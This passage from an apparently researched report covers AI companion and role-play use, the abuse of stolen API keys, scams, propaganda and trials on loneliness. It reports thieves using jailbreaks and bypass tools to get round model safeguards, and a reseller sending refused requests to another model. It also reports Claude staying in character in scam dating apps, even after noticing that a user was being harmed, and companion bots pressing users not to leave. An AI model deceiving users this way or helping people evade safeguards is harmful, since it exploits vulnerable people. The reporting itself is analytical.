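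Newer studies give some evidence of the trend but no better count. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) tracked participants' use of ChatGPT over time and found that they treated it as a companion less often than as an assistant or adviser, though the companion share gradually rose. Role-play made up 43.3% of their companion use and mental health 24.3%, so role-play may matter a lot to a minority of users despite its low share of ChatGPT use overall. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* describes a later Anthropic analysis of one million Claude conversations. About 6% asked for personal advice, and 12% of those, or about 0.7% of all conversations, concerned relationships. These users wanted advice about their relationships with other people, not a relationship with Claude.

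### Role-play on OpenRouter

Both companies were describing their own chat products, where they set the rules. Records from OpenRouter, an intermediary that offers hundreds of models, show a very different pattern of use. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They never saw the text itself, only records such as the model used, the number of tokens and a topic label.

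By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter, and role-play made up about 52% of those open-weight tokens. Programming came second, at roughly 15–20%. Proprietary models, which customers can reach only through a provider, still handled a lot of role-play, but their share of it fell quickly:

| Models handling the role-play | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
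| Proprietary | about 70% | about 42% |
| Open-weight, from outside China | about 22% | about 43% |
| Open-weight, from China | about 8% | about 15% |

(The last figure is the remainder after subtracting the other two.) These are shares of a changing total, so they don't show that the amount of role-play on proprietary models fell.

The topic labels came from a general-purpose text classifier that Google sells. OpenRouter ran it on a random 0.25% of prompts and replies, and the researchers grouped Google's categories into broader ones such as "programming" and "roleplay". The labels begin only in May 2025. The sample is large enough, since 0.25% of billions of requests is still millions, but who was in it and how much text the classifier received matter more than its size.

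OpenRouter sampled only customers who had agreed to share their prompts in return for a discount. This could bias the result in either direction. A person writing erotica might pay full price for privacy, which would make role-play look rarer than it is. But role-play customers tend to choose cheap models, so they may be especially keen on a discount. If the customer is the developer of a companion app, the developer agrees to share prompts on behalf of end users who may never have heard of OpenRouter.

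The classifier also processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, about 250 tokens. Nora's description and memories took up 600. If they came first in the request and OpenRouter's classifier started there, it would process nothing Daniel said. It would classify the whole evening from the description of a teasing bookseller, whether they talked about novels or had sex. It could also label an innocent conversation "adult" if the character's description was explicit.

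### How much of OpenRouter's traffic was sexual

Aubakirova and colleagues report that 15.4% of role-play tokens across all models, both open-weight and proprietary, were labelled "Adult". Almost 60% were labelled as role-playing games and 15.6% as writers' resources. The study's two published versions group the labels differently: the paper puts Google's "Adult" category inside role-play, while the web version lists it separately. The paper's description is probably right, because both versions report the 15.4% as part of role-play.

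The study doesn't give the adult share of all traffic, but its other figures allow an estimate:

1. Open-weight models handled about 33.3% of all tokens, and 52% of that was role-play. Open-weight role-play was therefore about 17.3% of all traffic.
2. Proprietary models handled 42% of role-play, which leaves 58% for open-weight models. If 17.3% of traffic was 58% of the role-play, all role-play was about 30% of traffic.
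3. The adult label covered 15.4% of role-play, and 15.4% of 30% is about 4.6% of traffic.

The second step is the weakest because it combines figures from slightly different periods. It also implies that role-play made up about 19% of the tokens on proprietary models, which seems high. The study describes role-play as a sliver of Claude's traffic, and programming took up most of the use of xAI's models until late November. But the researchers also say that role-play nearly rivalled programming in volume, which would be odd if its share were much below 30%. Counting only the open-weight role-play from the first step gives a more cautious adult share of 2.7%. All of these are shares of traffic that the classifier could place in a category, since the researchers left most of the rest out of their analysis.

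The labels themselves are a larger source of uncertainty. A fantasy adventure that becomes a sex scene in its tenth exchange would probably still have the "games" label. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) shows how easily such categories overlap. It sorted companion chats into topics, and one of its examples of "collaborative storytelling and character roleplay" is a romantic and intimate conversation between characters of different species. The table shows how the estimate changes if some of the games traffic was sexual, taking that traffic as 58% of role-play, the figure in the paper's appendix:

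| Share of games traffic that was sexual | Sexual share of all traffic | Counting only open-weight role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| 25% | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 13.3% | 7.7% |

No published figure shows which row is right. In WildChat, a loose comparison, 27% of fiction conversations were explicit. If the same share of role-play on OpenRouter were explicit, sexual content would be about 8% of all traffic. A range of 5–10% seems reasonable, but that estimate depends on a classifier that may have processed only the character descriptions. Within that range, most role-play on OpenRouter would not be sexual, so the 52% figure for role-play should not be read as a measure of erotica.

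### Why the shares differ so much

The studies' closest figures for sexual or role-play use look like this side by side:

| Source | Whose use | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Anonymous visitors to free chatbots | User messages | About 5.4% sexual |
| Gupta and colleagues | The English-speaking part of the same group | Conversations | 10% explicit |
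| Chatterji and colleagues | Adults logged in to ChatGPT | One message per conversation | 0.4% games and role-play |
| Anthropic | Users of Claude's consumer chatbot | Conversations | Under 0.1% romantic or sexual role-play |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | OpenRouter's customers | Tokens | About 30% role-play, 4.6% labelled adult (estimates) |

Part of the gap comes from whether use is measured in conversations, messages or tokens. Suppose a service handles 1,000 conversations in a day. In 995 of them, the user asks one question, and the question and answer total 500 tokens. The other five are role-play sessions like Daniel's, with 30 exchanges and 64,500 tokens each. Role-play then makes up 0.5% of that day's conversations, 13% of its user messages and 39% of its tokens.

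In their ChatGPT study, Chatterji and colleagues report percentages of messages, but they took only one message from each conversation, so a four-hour role-play counted the same as a single question. Their 0.4% is therefore closer to a share of conversations, and role-play probably made up a larger share of all messages.

Counting tokens instead of requests doesn't make role-play look larger in every comparison, though. Programming requests on OpenRouter often exceeded 20,000 input tokens, far more than requests in other categories, so role-play would probably look even larger relative to programming if the researchers had counted requests.

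The customers also differ. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025, many of whom wanted help with homework or emails. OpenRouter's customers are people who want to choose their own model, and developers who may have thousands of end users behind one account, so a single popular role-play app could noticeably change its percentages. OpenRouter's data also exclude companies that buy directly from a provider, which probably account for a great deal of ordinary business use. Its 30% figure should therefore not be applied to language models in general.

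Displacement, in which people turn to another model when one refuses, probably explains some of the remaining difference. ChatGPT and Claude both discourage sexual role-play, and Anthropic attributes its figure of under 0.1% partly to Claude's training. Low figures on such services may therefore be much lower than demand. On OpenRouter, a customer can resend a refused request to another model by changing the model's name. The differences between models there fit this explanation. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's traffic, while role-play and casual conversation often made up more than two thirds of the traffic to DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models.

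Lower prices would produce much the same pattern. Customers paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.39 for one of DeepSeek's popular models. An hour with Nora would cost about 12.5 cents on Claude and 2.5 cents on the DeepSeek model, a large difference for an app that charges a flat subscription. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that both looser filters and lower costs attract role-play to open-weight models, but they had no record of refusals, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

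The fall in the proprietary share from 70% to 42% is limited evidence that filters pushed customers to open-weight models. Filters could explain why people were already using open-weight models for role-play, but they could explain a change this large within about six months only if they had become much stricter, and the study offers no evidence that they did. New open-weight models kept appearing during those months, and customers may have preferred them. Direct evidence of displacement would require following the same customers from a refusal on one model to a request on another, as Latitude's software could have done in 2021.

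None of these collections includes conversations from companion services that run their own models, such as Character.AI, which has tens of millions of users. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined characters on Character.AI and found that most of their descriptions were openly intimate or suggested that intimacy was possible. Only 5% of the popular characters in the study had descriptions of non-intimate relationships, often with a family. One of these, a "happy awkward family", had more than 35 million interactions. These are percentages of characters, not of conversations, and a suggestive description doesn't show what users typed. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and OpenRouter's figures also leave out the conversations of people who run an open-weight model on their own computer.

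## Stolen access, scams and propaganda, 2023–2026

Some people use commercial models on somebody else's account. A thief who finds a customer's API key can run up charges until the customer or the provider notices. Criminals had long used stolen cloud accounts to send spam or mine cryptocurrency, and by 2024 they were also using them to run sex chatbots.

### Sex chat on a stranger's bill

A companion app that charges a flat subscription can lose money on users who talk for hours. Ian Ahl of the security company Permiso told Krebs on Security (2024), a news site about computer crime, that criminals avoid this by sending subscribers' messages through a stolen account, whose owner gets the bill.

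According to Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, the company first saw this happen to a client in February 2024. In nearly all the cases it investigated, someone had left a key exposed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The thieves used the keys on Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from Anthropic and other companies. Bedrock records prompts and replies only if the customer switches this on. None of Permiso's clients had, so they couldn't find out what the thieves had been doing.

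In June 2024 Permiso set up a decoy account that recorded everything, and on 25 June it put the account's key on GitHub. Strangers tried the key within minutes, and over the next six weeks attempts came from twelve different networks. On 5 August one operator's traffic rose sharply. Over two days the account handled more than 75,000 successful requests, nearly all from a single internet address.

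The prompts showed that the operator relied on jailbreaks to run a role-play service with many characters. Almost all the role-play was sexual. Permiso says "a small percentage" involved the sexual exploitation of children, but it gives no figure and doesn't explain how it sorted the prompts. Even 1% would be 750 requests. Each request is one turn in a conversation, so 750 could have come from hundreds of users or from a handful.

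Because one operator sent nearly all this traffic, we can't tell from the decoy what thieves in general do with stolen access. But a second security company, Sysdig, found much the same in 2024, when about 95% of the prompts it captured were role-play, mostly in English, with Korean a distant second. Both companies may still have caught only the careless operators. Ahl told Krebs on Security that some of these services check whether an account records prompts and avoid it if it does.

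Permiso's bill came to $3,500, mostly for the sex-chat requests, which cost at most 4.7 cents each. An hour of 30 exchanges like Daniel's with Nora would therefore cost up to $1.40. A subscriber paying $5 a month could use up the fee in under four hours, so a service like this might well lose money if it paid for its own model. Sysdig calculated that in the worst case a theft could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day, about 26 times what Permiso paid per day.

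Thieves on Bedrock used Anthropic's models most, especially Claude 3 Sonnet, even though they had to get around its restrictions. Paying customers on OpenRouter sent a lot of their role-play to cheaper models such as DeepSeek. Since the thieves weren't paying, price may explain more of the role-play on cheap models than refusals do. The comparison is loose because the two groups chose from different models in different years.

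Permiso never established who ran the service. Almost every character name it looked up also appeared on Chub, a site for role-play characters. Permiso calls this evidence circumstantial, and it is weak because anyone can copy a public character. Chub told Krebs on Security that it runs its own models on its own hardware and doesn't take part in or condone illegal activity.

AWS emailed Permiso on the first day to say its key was public. On 1 August it restricted the key, but the restrictions didn't cover Bedrock. AWS cut off the decoy's access to models about 35 hours after the surge began and 42 days after the first misuse. It said its services had worked as designed and that the researchers had deliberately ignored its warnings. That is fair, because an ordinary customer might have cancelled the key after the first email. Still, AWS added Bedrock to its automatic restrictions on 2 October,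 the day before Permiso's findings came out, which suggests that it saw a gap too.

### Microsoft goes to court

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through a cloud product called the Azure OpenAI Service. In December 2024 it sued in a federal court in Virginia over stolen access to that service. There were ten defendants, according to ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Sues Hackers Over Alleged Use Of Breached Azure OpenAI Services*. According to Choda's *Microsoft Azure OpenAI Abuse 2025*, Microsoft said the defendants had collected customers' keys from public sources and ran a business selling the access.

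According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, Microsoft alleged that the group used the keys, along with tools for getting round Microsoft's safeguards, to produce sexually explicit images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. The amended complaint named developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*.

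Microsoft alleged that some defendants used a relay program that sends many people's requests through stolen keys. Permiso had found the same program at its clients. One defendant allegedly had a version set up for Google's cloud, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, so the trade extended beyond Amazon and Microsoft.

The court granted Microsoft a temporary restraining order early in the case. It is unclear whether the court has since reached a final judgment. A defendant in Iran is unlikely to appear in court in Virginia, so the suit may have been more useful for exposing the group than for recovering money.

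### The resale trade in 2026

Nobody has published a count of stolen keys or of how many are used for sex chat. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, is the best recent evidence on the size of the wider trade in illicit access. It describes resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, then sell access through these accounts and stolen keys to customers in countries Anthropic doesn't serve.

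In the largest case, Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to train Alibaba's own models on the answers. On the busiest day they sent nearly 3 million, about 80 times the daily traffic on Permiso's decoy, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is accusing a competitor and has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. But if its numbers are even roughly right, the resale networks have ample capacity to supply a few sex-chat services.

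A reseller hides its customers even better than an ordinary app. Anthropic found more than a dozen unrelated customers behind one account, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Some resellers also cheat their customers. One group advertised discounted access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole the login details of everyone who signed up.

Another platform served life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Claude isn't available. Its developer built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Latitude and OpenAI agreed on the same design for AI Dungeon in 2021, but Anthropic hadn't agreed to this one. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. OpenAI's rule that intermediaries need its approval is easy to apply to a company like OpenRouter, but a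 reseller like this one won't seek approval.

### How a case gets into a threat report

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish threat reports about users they have banned for scams, propaganda and hacking. These reports contain evidence that hardly anyone else has. A social media company usually sees a propaganda campaign only after the posts go up, whereas the model's provider may see someone planning it and drafting the posts.

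But the provider chooses which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its 2026 cases, which it picked as the most notable and novel, "aren't typical misuse". Like OpenAI's 2022 review, the reports also give no rates and leave out anyone who escaped detection. Counting bans wouldn't solve this, because the count also depends on how much the provider investigates. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. With twice as many investigators, Anthropic might have banned 1,600 accounts for the same amount of misuse.

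A company may also prefer to report cases that concern its own business. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably originated in China. One blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and had links to fake accounts claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response, and the company might not have published a separate report on such small campaigns if they had been about a subject unrelated to its business.

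### Romance scams and fake personas

Of the criminal uses, scams most resemble companion products, since both depend on a character who seems to care about the user. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked what sort of woman they wanted and sent them to the messaging app Telegram, where human operators and automated software kept up the flirtation, then pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers took larger and larger payments until the victim had nothing more to send, then blocked him.

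The group used ChatGPT accounts and one API account. ChatGPT wrote advertisements, translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and produced daily reports on how much each victim might still pay. One user, who gave their occupation as "scammer", asked it for tax advice.

OpenAI thinks the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, mainly because what the scammers typed suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify these figures. The real numbers could be lower, since staff who report to a demanding boss have a reason to exaggerate.

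Another case in the same report is better corroborated. ChatGPT users posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover money that people had already lost to fraud. The FBI had publicly warned about this scam. OpenAI again couldn't confirm the losses.

Other scams follow similar scripts. Investment scams persuade people to put money into companies that don't exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a likely "task scam" from Cambodia, in which victims pay to unlock wages they have supposedly earned for trivial work. Anthropic (2025) reported on a Telegram bot for romance scams that advertised Claude as a "high EQ model" for writing emotionally intelligent messages. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, according to *'Vibe-hacking' is now a top AI threat*. These users were the people seeking help with their messages, not the victims.

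The largest romance case that either company has described used API access bought through resellers. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps advertised as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 per person. To reassure suspicious users, the studio paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more.

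Anthropic checked a sample of the conversations and found that Claude stayed in character in practically all of them. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. It told the characters never to reveal that they were automated, but in a companion app this could mean staying in character. No single exchange showed that the person believed they were talking to a human, or that they were paying by the message. In a few conversations, Claude did identify in its reasoning that the person was being harmed, for example after they disclosed a serious illness, but still replied as the character.

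Nora's developer could send Claude exactly the same text, but Daniel knows that Nora is artificial. A better classifier for individual messages would therefore do little to stop this kind of fraud. The provider would have to look at thousands of conversations together, or at the app itself.

### Propaganda and how far it spread

OpenAI had worried about automated propaganda since GPT-2, and by 2025 some of its customers and Anthropic's were producing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a firm that sold political influence and used Claude to decide when its fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts.

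Both companies use the Breakout Scale to rate how far such campaigns spread. The scale runs from one, for material that stays within a single community on a single platform, to six. It does not measure how many people changed their minds. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns but says it is still uncertain whether they affect public opinion.

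Producing more text doesn't seem to help propaganda campaigns much. In one of the nine campaigns in Anthropic's 2026 report, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Hardly anyone outside the network responded, and Anthropic rated the campaign a two. It gave a four to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, largely because the operation broadcast its material every day on an established radio station.

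OpenAI noticed a similar pattern in its February 2026 cases. One operation generated a single batch of posts, some of which got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The comparison is fairly convincing because the same operators used the same model to write all the posts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reports that people in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank that claimed to be based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. They used ChatGPT to write social media posts but not the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Typical posts got few views, although related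 Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of category three.

Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October did much better. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian group that ran a research centre in Latin America and an Iranian group that invented journalists. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI rated them five and four, while most campaigns it tracks get a one or a two.

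The Russians mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz. The government had to deny it, which is good evidence that the rumour had spread and doesn't depend on the operators' own boasts.

It is less clear how much ChatGPT contributed. The operators used it to fake leaked documents and write scripts for recordings, but NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that much of the centre's published research was the original work of local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The rating of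 five covers the whole campaign, most of which could have existed without a language model.

The Iranian group used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles, including republished copies, in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The group also generated batches of short social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. The long articles had the wider reach because real editors published them, although OpenAI had suspected in 2022 that short posts might be the greater risk.

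The companies' main cases differ in how the operators reached the model:

| Case | Access | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Dating apps, 2026 | Claude's API, through resellers | At least 25,000 people |
| Fake dating agency, 2026 | ChatGPT and one API customer | Hundreds of targets at a time, by the scammers' own account |
| Fake law firms, 2026 | ChatGPT | No count of victims |
| Automated fake news in Bangladesh, 2026 | Claude's API, from 29 accounts in rotation | Category three |
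| Campaigns on data centres and tariffs, 2026 | ChatGPT | Little or no engagement |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | ChatGPT | Low category three |
| Russian research centre, 2026 | ChatGPT | Category five |
| Iranian journalists, 2026 | ChatGPT | Category four |

Most of OpenAI's cases involve ChatGPT, but this may be because misuse of its API is harder to detect. People who use a chatbot for all their office work tend to reveal what they are doing. The Russian group discussed wages and dismissals with ChatGPT, which led OpenAI to conclude that the group probably controlled the research centre. An app that calls the API, however, sends only what the model needs to write the next reply. The dating apps' requests looked like ordinary role-play, and scammers are much harder to find if they don't also ask the model for help with things like tax.

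## How companion products affect the people who use them, 2023–2026

Unlike customers of the fraudulent dating apps, companion users know they are talking to a machine, but it is still hard to tell whether the machine is good for them. Heavy users tend to be lonelier than light users, but heavy use may not be the cause. Daniel may have given up his Thursday quiz because he would rather talk to Nora, or he may have turned to her after he stopped going. His father's death could also have caused both.

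Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning who talks to a companion. They have run several such trials since 2023, mostly with people who hadn't sought out a companion and who talked to one for 5 to 15 minutes a day. Observational studies can spend a year following people who talk to companions for hours, but those people chose how much to talk, so the studies are much weaker evidence of cause.

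### Relief after a short conversation

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School ran the best-known experiments with a favourable result. In one, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), he and his colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a chatbot, a human stranger or YouTube, or to do nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a stranger. It rose among those who did nothing, and the small fall among YouTube viewers could have been due to chance. The groups were small (54 people in the chatbot group) because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, but the results held with those people included.

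In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, and 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Each session lowered loneliness by about six points on average, or a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a small effect. The relief did not shrink much after the first day. But the researchers questioned the companion group right after a friendly chat, and loneliness fell over the week in both groups. A chat evidently makes people feel less lonely for a while, but the experiment didn't test whether a week of chats leaves anyone less lonely the week after.

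### Trials lasting several weeks

Longer trials have mostly found no lasting benefit. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Someone who is housebound may not have a willing stranger to text, though, whereas new students are surrounded by other people who need friends.

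Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika, a commercial product, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. People who thought of Replika as more humanlike did report that it had a larger effect on their dealings with friends and family, but this was a correlation, and the measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

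*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that attracted the most attention. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic, making nine groups. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut down.

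The assigned conditions made only small and inconsistent differences. For example, people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. More consistently, people who used ChatGPT more each day did worse on all four measures. However, participants chose how long to spend beyond a daily minimum, so this pattern is as ambiguous as the same pattern in surveys, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Every group also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT is better or worse than none.

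Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did control something close to the dose. These researchers, from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, wanted to vary how strongly a model tried to form a relationship. They could have done this with a system prompt, but participants might have talked the model out of it. Instead they used a steering vector. While a model processes text, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers. The researchers worked out which change to those numbers made the model joke, simulate emotion, claim to have had experiences and show interest in the user. Adding more or less of that change worked like turning a dial. (This requires direct access to the model, so they used the open-weight Llama-3.1-70B.)

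In one study, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about British politics. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. The difference in attachment grew over the month, with users of the warm versions feeling sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average.

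After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. The trial was large enough that its margins of error largely rule out a difference of more than 0.1 standard deviations. People who talked about personal matters ended up slightly worse off emotionally, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who talked about politics.

Kirk and colleagues were more worried about the 23% of participants who grew sadder at the end of conversations while liking the model less. They call this pattern a signal of dependency, and estimate that one more person fits it for every 23 who get a warm version of the model instead of a cold one. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access and it was normal to feel sorry about that.

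The best setting for a seller was moderately warm, about halfway between the model's normal behaviour and its warmest version. Attachment and the wish for more AI companionship peaked there, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored the warmth of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was already more than halfway to that peak. A developer who chose a model by asking users which reply they preferred would probably move closer to it. But preferences given after one conversation would overstate how much people like the warmth a month later.

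### Bots that resist a goodbye

A developer can also keep people talking by making it awkward to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied farewells in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* because many users say goodbye to a companion instead of just closing the app. They tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

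The companion tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. It never did so on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The audit can't show that any company planned this. On several apps, the researchers talked to popular characters rather than one official companion, and a model playing a clingy character may do this without being instructed to retain customers.

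To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned the companion's reply, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
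| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every tactic made people stay longer, and random assignment shows that the reply caused the increase. The paper describes the largest effect as 14 times more engagement, but measured in time, people stayed about six times as long, or 82 extra seconds. Participants had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not for reasons of their own. Three quarters of those who kept writing said again that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, such as one who offered to talk again after eight that evening.

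Anger helped to explain the extra messages people sent after every reply in the table, and curiosity explained why they stayed after the last one. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app. A company that measured only time spent would therefore count irritated customers as engaged.

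### Following users for a year

Most people who use AI for company don't use a companion app. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these users used general-purpose products like ChatGPT, and only 5% used a dedicated companion. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Robb and Mann in which about three quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. These figures measure how many people are exposed to the possible benefits and harms of companions, but not how many use one every night.

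Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still using the chatbots heavily, for companionship or to confide in them, had lower well-being than expected from their earlier answers. They also spent less time with other people in person, and the researchers conclude that this mainly explains the lower well-being.

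The data don't fully support that conclusion. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. They also measured it at the same time as current chatbot use and well-being, so unhappy people may simply have been going out less and chatting more. The effect through in-person contact is tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations. For intensity of use, the effect not explained by in-person contact is about three times as large, though it could be due to chance.

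The people who returned for the second survey were also not typical, because heavy users were less likely to return and people with low well-being were more likely to. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction cannot show what happened to the 743 people who did not return. A quarter of those who did return had stopped using the chatbots, which shows that many people can stop.

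In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to try to establish whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. If chatbot use tends to rise before loneliness does, then loneliness alone can't explain the link between them. When they measured emotional isolation with a single question, they found that chatbot use did tend to rise first. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

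Loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other, but the evidence for this is weak because the result changes with the questionnaire. The order of events also doesn't rule out a third cause. A bereavement, for example, might lead someone to a chatbot at once and isolate them over the following months. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* quotes the researchers' warning that their analyses were exploratory.

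Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts instead of questionnaires. They identified 3,451 people who had written about "my Replika" and compared their posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They matched these people with similar Reddit users who talked about ChatGPT, used voice assistants or did not discuss AI. Language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased more in Replika users' posts than in those of the comparison groups.

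Matching on earlier posts is better than comparing users with everyone else, but it doesn't account for what happened in the week someone downloaded Replika. The study also drew its Replika users from posts made from January 2023 onwards. In February, Replika removed erotic role-play and distressed users filled the forums, so some of the increase may reflect losing a companion rather than having one.

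A survey of 404 regular companion users by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found no direct link between how much people used a companion and how lonely they were. Personality, the size of a person's social circle and problematic use were more closely associated with loneliness. This is some reason to doubt that hours of use are the right thing to worry about, though a survey at a single point in time can't settle the question.

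### The benefits that users describe

Replika's users often credit it with helping them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 19.5% of the app's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and 89% of the Replika reviews that mentioned it were positive. Reviews are a poor estimate of how many people benefit, because people who soon find the app useless usually delete it without writing one. The researchers also warn that lonely people may just give higher ratings.
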